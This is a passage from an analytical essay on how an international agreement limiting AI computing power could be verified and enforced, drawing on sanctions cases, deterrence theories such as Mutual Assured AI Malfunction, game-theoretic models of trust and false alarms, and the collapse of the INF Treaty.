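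The finding had an unusually direct effect because an American law of 1991 requires the president to impose sanctions once the government determines that a state has used chemical weapons. In that sense the evidence did cause the sanctions, though officials had some choice about whether and when to make the determination. A compute agreement with automatic penalties would probably be weakened by the same discretion. Officials would push for a formal finding on thin evidence if they wanted sanctions, or find reasons to keep investigating if they feared a trade war.

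A mistake would also have done less harm here than at Al-Shifa. The United States had little trade with Sudan to restrict, the law exempts humanitarian aid, and a later government can lift sanctions if the finding proves wrong.

### A vote on Thursday, an attack on Friday

On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, declared that Iran had breached its duties to account for nuclear material. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Early the next morning Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire began two days later.

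The board's finding mainly concerned the past. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had failed to explain them. The IAEA linked the sites to a secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Its inspectors had also measured Iran's current stock of uranium and found about 409 kg enriched to 60%, a much higher level than power stations need. By the agency's standard, 42 kg of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. These findings were well established, though Iran disputed what they meant.

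Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu went further in Israel's public case for war, saying that Iran was taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have one within a year, or even months. His claim depended on secret intelligence about Iran's intentions. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and in June President Trump said she was wrong. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said after the attack began that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

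The board's vote can't have made Israel decide to attack. Netanyahu said that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April. But the vote made the attack easier to justify, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for it.

The uranium itself, however, probably was a large part of Israel's motive. A nuclear-armed Iran would have been much harder to attack or threaten, and no Iranian promise could have reassured Israel about how Iran would behave then. Attacking had also become less risky, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, but Iran could rebuild both. Both theories would predict an attack in these circumstances, even if nobody knew whether Iran had decided to build a bomb.

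The IAEA's finding may have been entirely accurate, but the agency could not control how a government that had already chosen war would use it. Any inspection agency could face the same problem. Inspectors who expected a true finding about a data centre to be used this way might hesitate to publish it, and the agreement would then lose much of its value.

### When both sides have nuclear weapons

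Unlike Sudan and Iran, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They are also doubtful because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is unclear whether a cyberattack could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

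But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think either power might take a similar risk to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The two sides could also misjudge a war's outcome, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and measurements of its abilities are unreliable. A race would also increase the danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

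Disbelief is probably a weaker safeguard than it was, now that the White House uses the term "super intelligence" in its dialogue with Beijing. Fear of nuclear retaliation is still a strong safeguard, but it mainly discourages open attacks, and a government can damage a data centre covertly.

### Sabotage by degrees

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence based on the possibility of attack. They argue that any state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and that this expectation should discourage it from trying.

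They argue that this situation already exists between the great powers, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Putting a large data centre underground, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long. They describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions. The last column below adds the harm each action might do to a lawful project.

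| Action | Examples | Likely harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Reading developers' messages; spying on their devices and buildings | Stolen secrets, and a diplomatic row if the target finds out |
| **Covert sabotage** | Stealing model weights; degrading training; making chips fail more often | Wasted weeks and money |
| **Overt sabotage** | Cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant; deleting code | Loss of services that customers depend on, and a public crisis |
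| **Physical attack** | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Deaths, and pressure to strike back |
| **Broader hostilities** | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI | War |

The ladder is useful because, by the threshold formula, a 5% suspicion might justify more spying on a Chinese laboratory but not bombing a building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that no state mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend inspections to avoid attacks on data centres that only serve customers. They recommend putting data centres in remote places so that an attack would not put a city at risk.

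Covert sabotage could interfere with monitoring of an agreement. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer may not realise somebody has tampered with one. Tampering that makes chips fail or corrupts a calculation could also make honest work fail a compliance check. American analysts who did not know about their own government's sabotage might then report the failed check as evidence of Chinese cheating.

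Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that some actors will always be unaware of the rules of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will change what a dangerous project needs. However, they accept that an open race would also raise the risk of escalation.

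### A cloud service that looks like a dash

MAIM depends on what a rival believes about a project, and that belief may be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold raises this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is making a dash for superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials start their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

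A dash and a cloud service would both require the chips. Suppose that in any year China has a 20% chance of starting a huge cloud project and a 1% chance of starting a secret dash, and that either would involve the same enormous purchase. If nothing else would explain the purchase, the chance that it is for a dash is about 5%. Counting the chips more accurately would not change this figure. The government would need to find something that a dash requires and a cloud service doesn't.

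Arnold doubts that chips and data centres are the best things to watch. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, which satellites can't see. Arnold also worries that progress could be sudden and that the work may be spread across many laboratories. A government that feared a sudden breakthrough might not wait for better evidence, particularly if it thought its rival was also considering an attack. The spying that MAIM requires could make matters worse, since the stolen files that reassure a government could also help it catch up.

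Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden progress raise the risk of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. In their view, states will spy on each other and consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so agreed steps, regular talks and inspections are better than leaving everybody guessing.

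They also think there will be more time than critics fear. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft, has argued that the gap could be only days or weeks. If he is right, a government would have to act on the first report it received.

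The comparison with an uncontrolled race is fair and answers the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that mistaken sabotage would be rare. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A guilty government might understand this message, but one that had crossed no line might reasonably conclude that the attack was simply hostile. If the sabotage were covert, the innocent government might not notice any message.

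Mistakes would also weaken deterrence, which depends on rivals leaving lawful projects alone. Suppose a state values success in a forbidden project at 1 and counts sabotage as a loss of 1. If rivals sabotage 60% of forbidden projects, cheating is worth $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the state will comply if its lawful projects are safe from attack. But if rivals also sabotage 20% of lawful projects by mistake, complying is worth $-0.2$ as well, and the state loses nothing by cheating.

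Hendrycks and Khoja also report an objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The objection is that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. That seems right, but a state that fortified its data centres against sabotage would look more suspicious, even if it only feared being attacked by mistake.

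### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make the threat of destruction part of the agreement. It would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each government could easily destroy the other's data centres. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

The idea makes some sense as a response to the commitment problem. Fearon noted that a rising state may have reason to give away part of its new strength, because this can save it from a preventive attack. A country that puts its chips within its rival's reach is less able to exploit them, so its promise of restraint is easier to believe. An attack on them would also probably kill far fewer people than one on data centres near Shanghai or in Virginia.

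Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks vulnerability could have the opposite effect. A government might seize or sabotage the data centres within its reach, or destroy them in a hurry during a false alarm. He compares data centres unfavourably with nuclear forces such as submarines, which can survive a first strike and retaliate. In his view, having valuable assets that an enemy can destroy at any moment creates pressure to use them before losing them.

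That pressure is probably weaker than he suggests. China would retaliate with the missiles or troops near Mongolia, not with the chips in Canada. If the United States destroyed the Chinese data centres, China could still destroy the American ones a week later, so it would not need to strike first. The pressure would be real if the chips in Canada were close to finishing a decisive training run, because China would then want to complete it and copy the weights before anybody could stop it.

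His point about false alarms is stronger. As in the simplified game, a government might attack on fairly weak evidence if the attack would be easy, effective and unlikely to kill many people. At MIRI's price for chips, a million H100s at one site would be worth about $31 billion, and nobody could restore the site if the alarm proved false. In the game, easy attacks did no harm once monitoring was good enough to make cheating pointless, so the hostages are much safer if Plan A's monitoring works as well as its designers hope. Friedman notes that the designers themselves estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Moving the data centres home after a collapse would take a long time, and the two governments would trust each other less than ever.

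Destroying the hostage data centres might not stop the activity that caused the alarm. If the United States suspected a secret cluster in western China, bombing declared Chinese data centres in Canada would punish China but leave the cluster running.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Plan A for offering no procedure to settle a dispute before it reaches this point. In one episode of the scenario, the two governments disagree about a new way of training AI, and their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

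One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present, and the group would welcome a better proposal. The essay's author answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because the sign of danger is clear. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of an AI emergency might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's might also gain from the mutual destruction of computing power, and provoke it on purpose.

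Plan A's openness about research would help, since each government would at least know what the dispute was about. But two governments that can wreck each other's economies also need an agreed way to investigate a dispute before either acts on it.

### What MIRI's draft allows

MIRI's draft agreement also allows for the use of force. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these are not enough, countries could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence by other means, depending on how serious the situation was. They compare this with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would make it harder for countries outside the agreement to start a superintelligence project.

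Starting with milder measures gives an accused state time to answer, but there is little time if a training run has already begun. The sanctions on Sudan took effect about two months after the State Department's finding. In 60 days, a thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than two and a half times the draft's upper limit. Such slow sanctions might discourage later runs but would come too late to stop the current one. A government that believed the run could kill everyone would therefore feel pressure to go straight to sabotage. If it shared the values of MIRI's researchers, it might do so even if it thought the chance of that outcome was only a few per cent.

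Enforcement would be simpler against a smaller country. The United States and China could examine the evidence separately, and each would have some reason to object if the other exaggerated. If China were the suspect, only the United States would have the power to enforce the agreement, and it would also be the accuser and the source of much of the evidence.

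## How mutual suspicion feeds on itself

An innocent state that fears sabotage may hide its chips or restrict inspections, which makes it look guiltier. In a suspicion spiral like this, each side's response to suspicion gives the other more reason to suspect it. But suspicion can also grow because the other side is cheating, and a response that would calm a frightened government may encourage a government that is cheating.

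### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two theories of how governments mishandle their rivals. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. The rival becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse, so the government decides the punishment was too mild and increases it. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, and the rival takes them as weakness and demands more. When the government finally threatens to fight, the rival doesn't believe it.

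| | The rival is mainly afraid | The rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | The rival arms itself, and the conflict worsens | The rival holds back |
| **Conciliation** | The rival calms down | The rival demands more |

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, though he thinks neither war fits its model neatly. He also argues that people who quarrel over the models are mostly disagreeing about a particular state's intentions.

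A government may take a side in this dispute without realising it. Jervis cites Richard Perle, an American official who favoured building more weapons whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt, reasoning that if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, the only loss would be money. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union would see the weapons as a threat. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was sure China understood that the American troops advancing through Korea towards its border were no danger. China attacked them, and American leaders concluded that China was implacably hostile.

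Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are dramatic and cooperative ones are easy to overlook. Under a compute agreement, one refused inspection would probably attract more attention than many uneventful ones.

However, Jervis does not think most wars are misunderstandings. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* he finds it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to call off immediately after it began. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* his surprise that Jervis argued the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that a state may take such steps knowing how others will see them. Correcting its misperceptions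 would not stop that kind of spiral.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) suggests some ways to choose between firmness and concessions. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are also riskier when the rival can use what it gains to take more. Computing power is like this, since a state may be able to use a lead in AI to extend that lead. But firmness is dangerous against a government that believes its claims are legitimate, even if they aren't.

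### How trust falls and recovers

Suspicion can grow even between governments that reason perfectly. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, analysed an arms race in which states are unsure of each other's aims. He found that a buildup makes even an unbiased rival more fearful, because an aggressive state is more likely to arm than a peaceful one, so by Bayes' rule arming is evidence of aggression.

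Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is aggressive. An aggressive China would be 90% likely to expand its military computing this year, and a peaceful one 40% likely. If China expands, the probability that it is aggressive rises to 49%. But if the United States has just expanded its own military computing, a peaceful China would be nervous and perhaps 80% likely to do the same, so the Chinese expansion should raise the probability only to 33%. An American analyst who forgets her own government's expansion will arrive at 49%, which is the mistake Jervis describes.

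In Kydd's later work, trust is the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Suppose a trustworthy state values mutual restraint at 3, exploiting the other's restraint at 2, mutual cheating at 1 and being exploited at 0. If its trust is $t$, and it expects only trustworthy states to show restraint, it should do so itself when

$$3t > 2t + (1-t), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad t > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

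Two trustworthy states that each put the figure at 40% will therefore both cheat, and each will take the other's cheating as confirmation.

A gesture of goodwill can get them out of this if it would hurt an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one. Simply wasting money would not work. Suppose an untrustworthy state values exploitation at 5. It gains 4 if the other side trusts it, whereas a trustworthy state gains only 2, so the untrustworthy state would be willing to spend more to appear trustworthy. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A Soviet Union that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. Similarly, a state could move its chips into monitored buildings before an agreement required it to, which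 would be a large sacrifice only if it had planned to use them in secret.

If 80% of trustworthy states and 20% of untrustworthy ones would make such a gesture, seeing one raises trust from 40% to 73%, well above the threshold. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects, though the players risked much less than a government does.

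### When an alarm interrupts cooperation

Suppose two governments trust each other enough to sign an agreement. Neither cheats, but each has a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. That makes 120 chances for a false alarm in five years. If the first false alarm ends the agreement, the probability that it lasts five years is $0.99^{120}$, or about 30%.

A milder rule is tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other side appeared to do last time. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In his game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players therefore have the payoffs of the untrustworthy state in the last example, and only the prospect of retaliation keeps them cooperating. Without errors,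 two tit-for-tat players each get 3 points every month.

Now suppose the United States wrongly sees a Chinese violation in March. It retaliates in April, China retaliates in May, the United States retaliates in June, and so on. Each averages 2.5 a month until another error ends the quarrel or makes both defect at once. If false alarms and missed violations are equally common, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible situations, and their average is

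$$\frac{3 + 5 + 0 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

Making both errors rarer does not improve this long-run average, because quarrels start less often but also last longer. Eliminating only the missed violations lowers it. Once both sides are defecting, each sees this correctly and keeps retaliating, so the payoff stays at 1 permanently. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the two sides reach mutual defection after about twelve and a half years on average.

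Forgiveness solves most of the problem. If each side ignores a random third of the apparent violations it sees, a false alarm leads on average to two retaliations before peace returns. With both kinds of error at 1%, the average rises to about 2.98 retaliations.

Forgiving violations leaves a state worse off if the other side really is cheating. Against strict tit for tat, a state that defects every month soon gets only 1 a month. Against the forgiving version, it gets 5 in one month out of three and 1 in the others, an average of 2.33, while the forgiving state's average falls from 1 to 0.67. Constant cheating still yields less than the 3 from cooperation. Cheating for a single month gains 2 but brings a two-thirds chance of losing 3 the next month, so the expected gain is zero. Forgiving a third of violations is therefore about as lenient as a government can safely be in this game. If it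 forgave half, the other side could gain from occasional cheating.

### Punishments that end

These figures assume that each side detects 99% of violations. A compute monitor might miss most of them, in which case retaliating for a single month would not deter anyone. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984 in cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that somebody has cheated, or only that customers are buying less.

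In their model, the companies respond to any price below an agreed level with a price war of fixed length, then cooperate again. Nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The companies know this but have to fight anyway, like the inspector who has promised to punish every double alarm.

The same method works with Axelrod's payoffs. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of occurring in an honest month and a 90% chance if one side cheats. After any alarm, both sides stop cooperating for $T$ months. Each of those months costs a state a little under 2, so cheating raises its expected punishment by about

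$$(0.90 - 0.02) \times T \times 1.9.$$

A state gains 2 by cheating, so punishment must last at least two months to deter it. False alarms occur about once every 50 months of cooperation, and the average payoff is 2.92. If the monitor catches only 20% of violations, punishment must last seven months, so honest states are punished for longer after a false alarm and the average payoff falls to 2.75.

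Suspending the compute limits would be a bad punishment. A state could finish a large training run before the suspension ended, and nobody could take away what it had learned. Daley suggests more intensive inspections or suspending access to each other's markets, both of which governments can reverse.

Companies that all see the same price agree on when a price war should begin, but governments may not see the same alarm. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about a rival's aims or strength, errors in observing what it does, and uncertainty about what it believes. A false alarm can produce all three. If a faulty American sensor led the United States to suspend trade without showing China the reading, China would see an unprovoked breach. The two governments could limit the punishment more easily if both could see the same alarm.

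### What inspectors learn by accident

Openness could prevent many errors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to it is the other information inspectors would gain. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But if they also reveal too much about the inspected state's military weaknesses, the inspecting state may do better to exploit that information than to keep the agreement.

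Suppose cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors have at least a 50% chance of catching it. Each 10 percentage points of detection also gives the inspecting state 1.5 units of military information, and that state will break the agreement once it has more than 6 units. The other state can then safely allow at most 40% detection, which is less than the 50% needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. If a new method leaks half as much information, the limit rises to 80%, and any level of detection between 50% and 80% will work.

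In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed to other countries that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The head of its navy ministry called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on large warships were easier to agree on because spies could watch the shipyards, so no country had to let inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman also explain Iraq's obstruction this way. The organisation that hid the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

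Their best example of escaping the problem is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. By 1987 the two sides had settled on much narrower access. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory could tell whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets.

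The model includes missed violations but not false alarms. Adding false alarms would give an honest state another reason to limit inspections, since each one could lead to a wrongful accusation.

### Daley's loop

Compute is difficult to limit by agreement because it has both civilian and military uses, a problem that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) discusses. The same chips in a data centre may serve customers, train commercial models and analyse intelligence. In Daley's account of what could happen when states try to monitor compute, fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials on the other side could then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more access, so the fear of spying would grow.

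AI could strengthen this loop, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other information in them. Even reports that give only totals might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what its rival's future software might find in records handed over today. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Fear of sabotage adds to the problem. Arnold suggests in AI Frontiers that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, and a rival that saw through this would know the state had lied.

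A loop of this kind doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose each unit of doubt leads to restrictions that create $g$ more units, which lead to further restrictions, and so on. If $g$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

At $g = 0.5$ the original doubt doubles, and at $g = 0.9$ it grows tenfold. If $g$ is 1 or more, doubt grows without limit. Daley hopes only to slow the loop, but that could help a great deal, since reducing $g$ from 0.9 to 0.7 would cut the total doubt by two thirds.

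Daley would do this partly through what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the other side has collected and kept. The sensor at the Soviet factory did something similar for missiles. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this approach can work for advanced computing against a determined state.

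States that distrust each other sometimes accept intrusive monitoring. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leadership or other domestic upheaval can create enough uncertainty about a rival to make an agreement possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk, provided that verification is intensive.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty is a good test of these theories because it began with a successful compromise over inspections and ended in mutual accusations. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so inspectors had no right of access when the dispute began.

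In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. American officials had suspected this for some time and had raised it privately. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and the delay before the announcement fits that complaint. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017, which made it easier for Russia to dismiss the charge as vague.

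In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had cheated. The treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested it at a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile that the treaty banned.

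Russia denied this and made three accusations of its own. It said that American launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles, that the targets used in American missile-defence tests were really forbidden missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three and said that the Romanian base lacked the software and equipment to fire cruise missiles.

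In October 2018 President Trump said he would withdraw the United States from the treaty, and in December his government gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow and said the missile could fly only 480 km. The United States and its main allies did not attend. Seeing the canister would have told them little, because it could not show how far the missile flew.

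Washington wanted Russia to destroy the missiles. If Russia was telling the truth, destroying them would have been close to the kind of gesture Kydd's theory recommends. An honest Russia would have given up fairly little, since by its own account an older missile flew 490 km. It did say the new missile was more accurate and carried a heavier warhead. Russia's refusal is some evidence of guilt, but a proud government might also refuse an ultimatum over a lawful missile.

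The United States suspended its obligations in early February 2019, Russia immediately did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States fired a cruise missile more than 500 km from a ground-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania. American officials said that the Romanian launchers were configured differently, but the test made Russia's complaint look more reasonable than Washington had acknowledged.

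These events look like a spiral because each accusation and suspension brought another, but Jervis warns against inferring too much from such a pattern. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, but in his view the threats mostly revealed that their aims were incompatible, since Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States to prevent it.

The INF dispute, too, probably arose more from a real violation than from a misunderstanding. The Dutch government said in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed the missile's development, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American charge the next month. In October 2025 Reuters reported Ukrainian statements that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown about 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it isn't neutral, but this is much better evidence of range than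 a canister. Both sides also had reasons to leave the treaty that had little to do with suspicion. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries near Russia could build such missiles, and Trump made the same objection about China.

Mutual suspicion made the dispute harder to repair. An exchange of visits could have addressed both sides' main complaints, with Americans examining the Russian missile and Russians examining the launchers in Romania. Putin proposed a similar exchange in October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended.

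## How a suspicion can be settled before it becomes a crisis

The INF Treaty had a commission where Russia and the United States could raise complaints, but by 2014 the treaty no longer had inspectors who could check the answers. The parties to a compute agreement could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to do after a suspicious finding.

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published *After Detection—What?* Iklé argued that detection deters violators only if they expect to suffer for it, while most people debating a nuclear test ban were asking how to detect secret tests (Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). His earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considers four possible consequences of a violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political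 reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought restoration, which only takes away what the violator gained, was a weak deterrent. Suppose a successful violation is worth 10 to a state, and monitors catch 90% of violations. If a state that is caught loses only its gain, cheating is still worth $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ on average. If it also suffers a penalty of 2, the average falls to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$.

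Iklé worried about guilty states escaping punishment, but after an ambiguous finding a government also has to worry about punishing an innocent one. If the United States responded to a false alarm by resuming large training runs, it would end the agreement by mistake. Iklé wanted evidence that would impress the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts thinks many American allies have doubted US evidence since the yellow rain allegations, though he adds that they may also find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it.

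### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for clarification. A question can resolve a suspicion caused by late paperwork or a misread rule, and answering it takes an innocent company only some staff time. But a guilty state can easily lie in its answer, and the question may reveal what the monitor has noticed.

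If the answer is unsatisfactory, the monitor can investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by interviewing more employees or checking more records. If a violation appears in ten separate records, a monitor that checks 1% of records has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, and a monitor that checks 20% has an 89% chance. Checking 20% will also turn up about twenty times as many innocent errors at that site, and it will miss a violation at another site. Baker and colleagues think the expense of these investigations would give operators a reason to keep good records.

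The next response is to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A compliance test might usually release only "yes" or "no", which protects secrets but doesn't explain a failure. The two sides could let the test release more information, or let more people read the company's declarations, starting with its own employees. They might eventually let foreign inspectors read its code. But even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm, and once it is revealed, an innocent company can't make it secret again. A rival might also exaggerate its suspicions to get this access.

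In extreme cases the monitor could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator turns off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation at a declared data centre but not at a secret one. Idling 10,000 H100 chips would cost $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, a rough rental price that Baker and colleagues use.

Finally, the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest this to deter a state from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one. If each ambiguous finding carried a 30% chance of a penalty, a state with ten of them would have a 97% chance of at least one penalty. But an honest state with ten unexplained faults would face the same risk, so a large country with many data centres could be punished mainly for its size.

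Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a series of steps that reliably establishes either technical error or malice. That may be possible for a failed hash, because investigators can examine the equipment, but it is harder for missing chips.

### Thirty thousand missing chips

In the earlier example, monitors could not trace 30,000 of a country's 2 million AI chips. Scrap, resale, storage and poor records could explain all of them, or the government could have put some in a secret cluster. Suppose the country is China. The table compares a case where every missing chip has an innocent explanation with one where 10,000 are in a secret cluster. Its times and numbers are invented.

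| | All 30,000 chips have innocent explanations | 10,000 chips are in a secret cluster |
|---|---|---|
| **Weeks 1–3: clarification** | China supplies owners' records for 27,000 chips | China supplies records for 27,000 chips, but 10,000 of the records are false |
| **Weeks 4–5: focused investigation** | Inspectors ask to see 100 of these chips at random and find them all | Inspectors cannot find about 37 of the 100, or China refuses them entry |
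| **Weeks 6–9: more intrusive checks** | Inspectors read resellers' private accounts and trace 2,500 of the other 3,000 chips | The accounts contradict the false records, or China withholds them |
| **Week 10 onwards: pause or penalties** | The agreement continues with 500 chips unexplained | China faces partial penalties until it opens the sites |

The two cases look the same for three weeks. The inspectors can tell them apart once they choose which chips to see, because China could not have prepared all 10,000 false records for a visit. An honest country would also make some clerical errors, but a few missing chips in a sample of 100 would look very different from 37 missing chips.

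If China brought the chips back to the warehouse before the visit, the inspectors would find nothing wrong. But China would have had to interrupt its training run, and the inspectors could put seals on the chips to prevent China from secretly moving them back. Claiming that the chips had been scrapped would be a more plausible lie, since 10,000 dead chips out of 2 million isn't obviously too many. An agreement could guard against this by requiring owners to keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them. Such a rule would not be foolproof. In 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to destroy its weapons under supervision, but Iraq destroyed many of them in secret.

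China could also leave its secret chips among the 3,000 it couldn't explain, but its cluster would then be smaller. At 40% of peak speed, 3,000 chips could perform about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, a tenth of what all 30,000 could, and 500 could perform $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. The investigation therefore limits the size of a possible violation even when it can't rule one out. The last 500 chips could still pass MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two months, so the United States would have to accept a small uncertainty or keep looking indefinitely. Neither of Cankaya's two findings covers this outcome.

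A precautionary pause would do little here. Turning off all 1.97 million known chips would cost about $95 million a day at the same rental price, and the secret cluster would keep running.

### The commission and the Siberian radar

The best-known clarification body is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 under their first agreements on strategic weapons. Delegations met in private, usually twice a year in Geneva. Neither side could outvote the other, and there was no judge.

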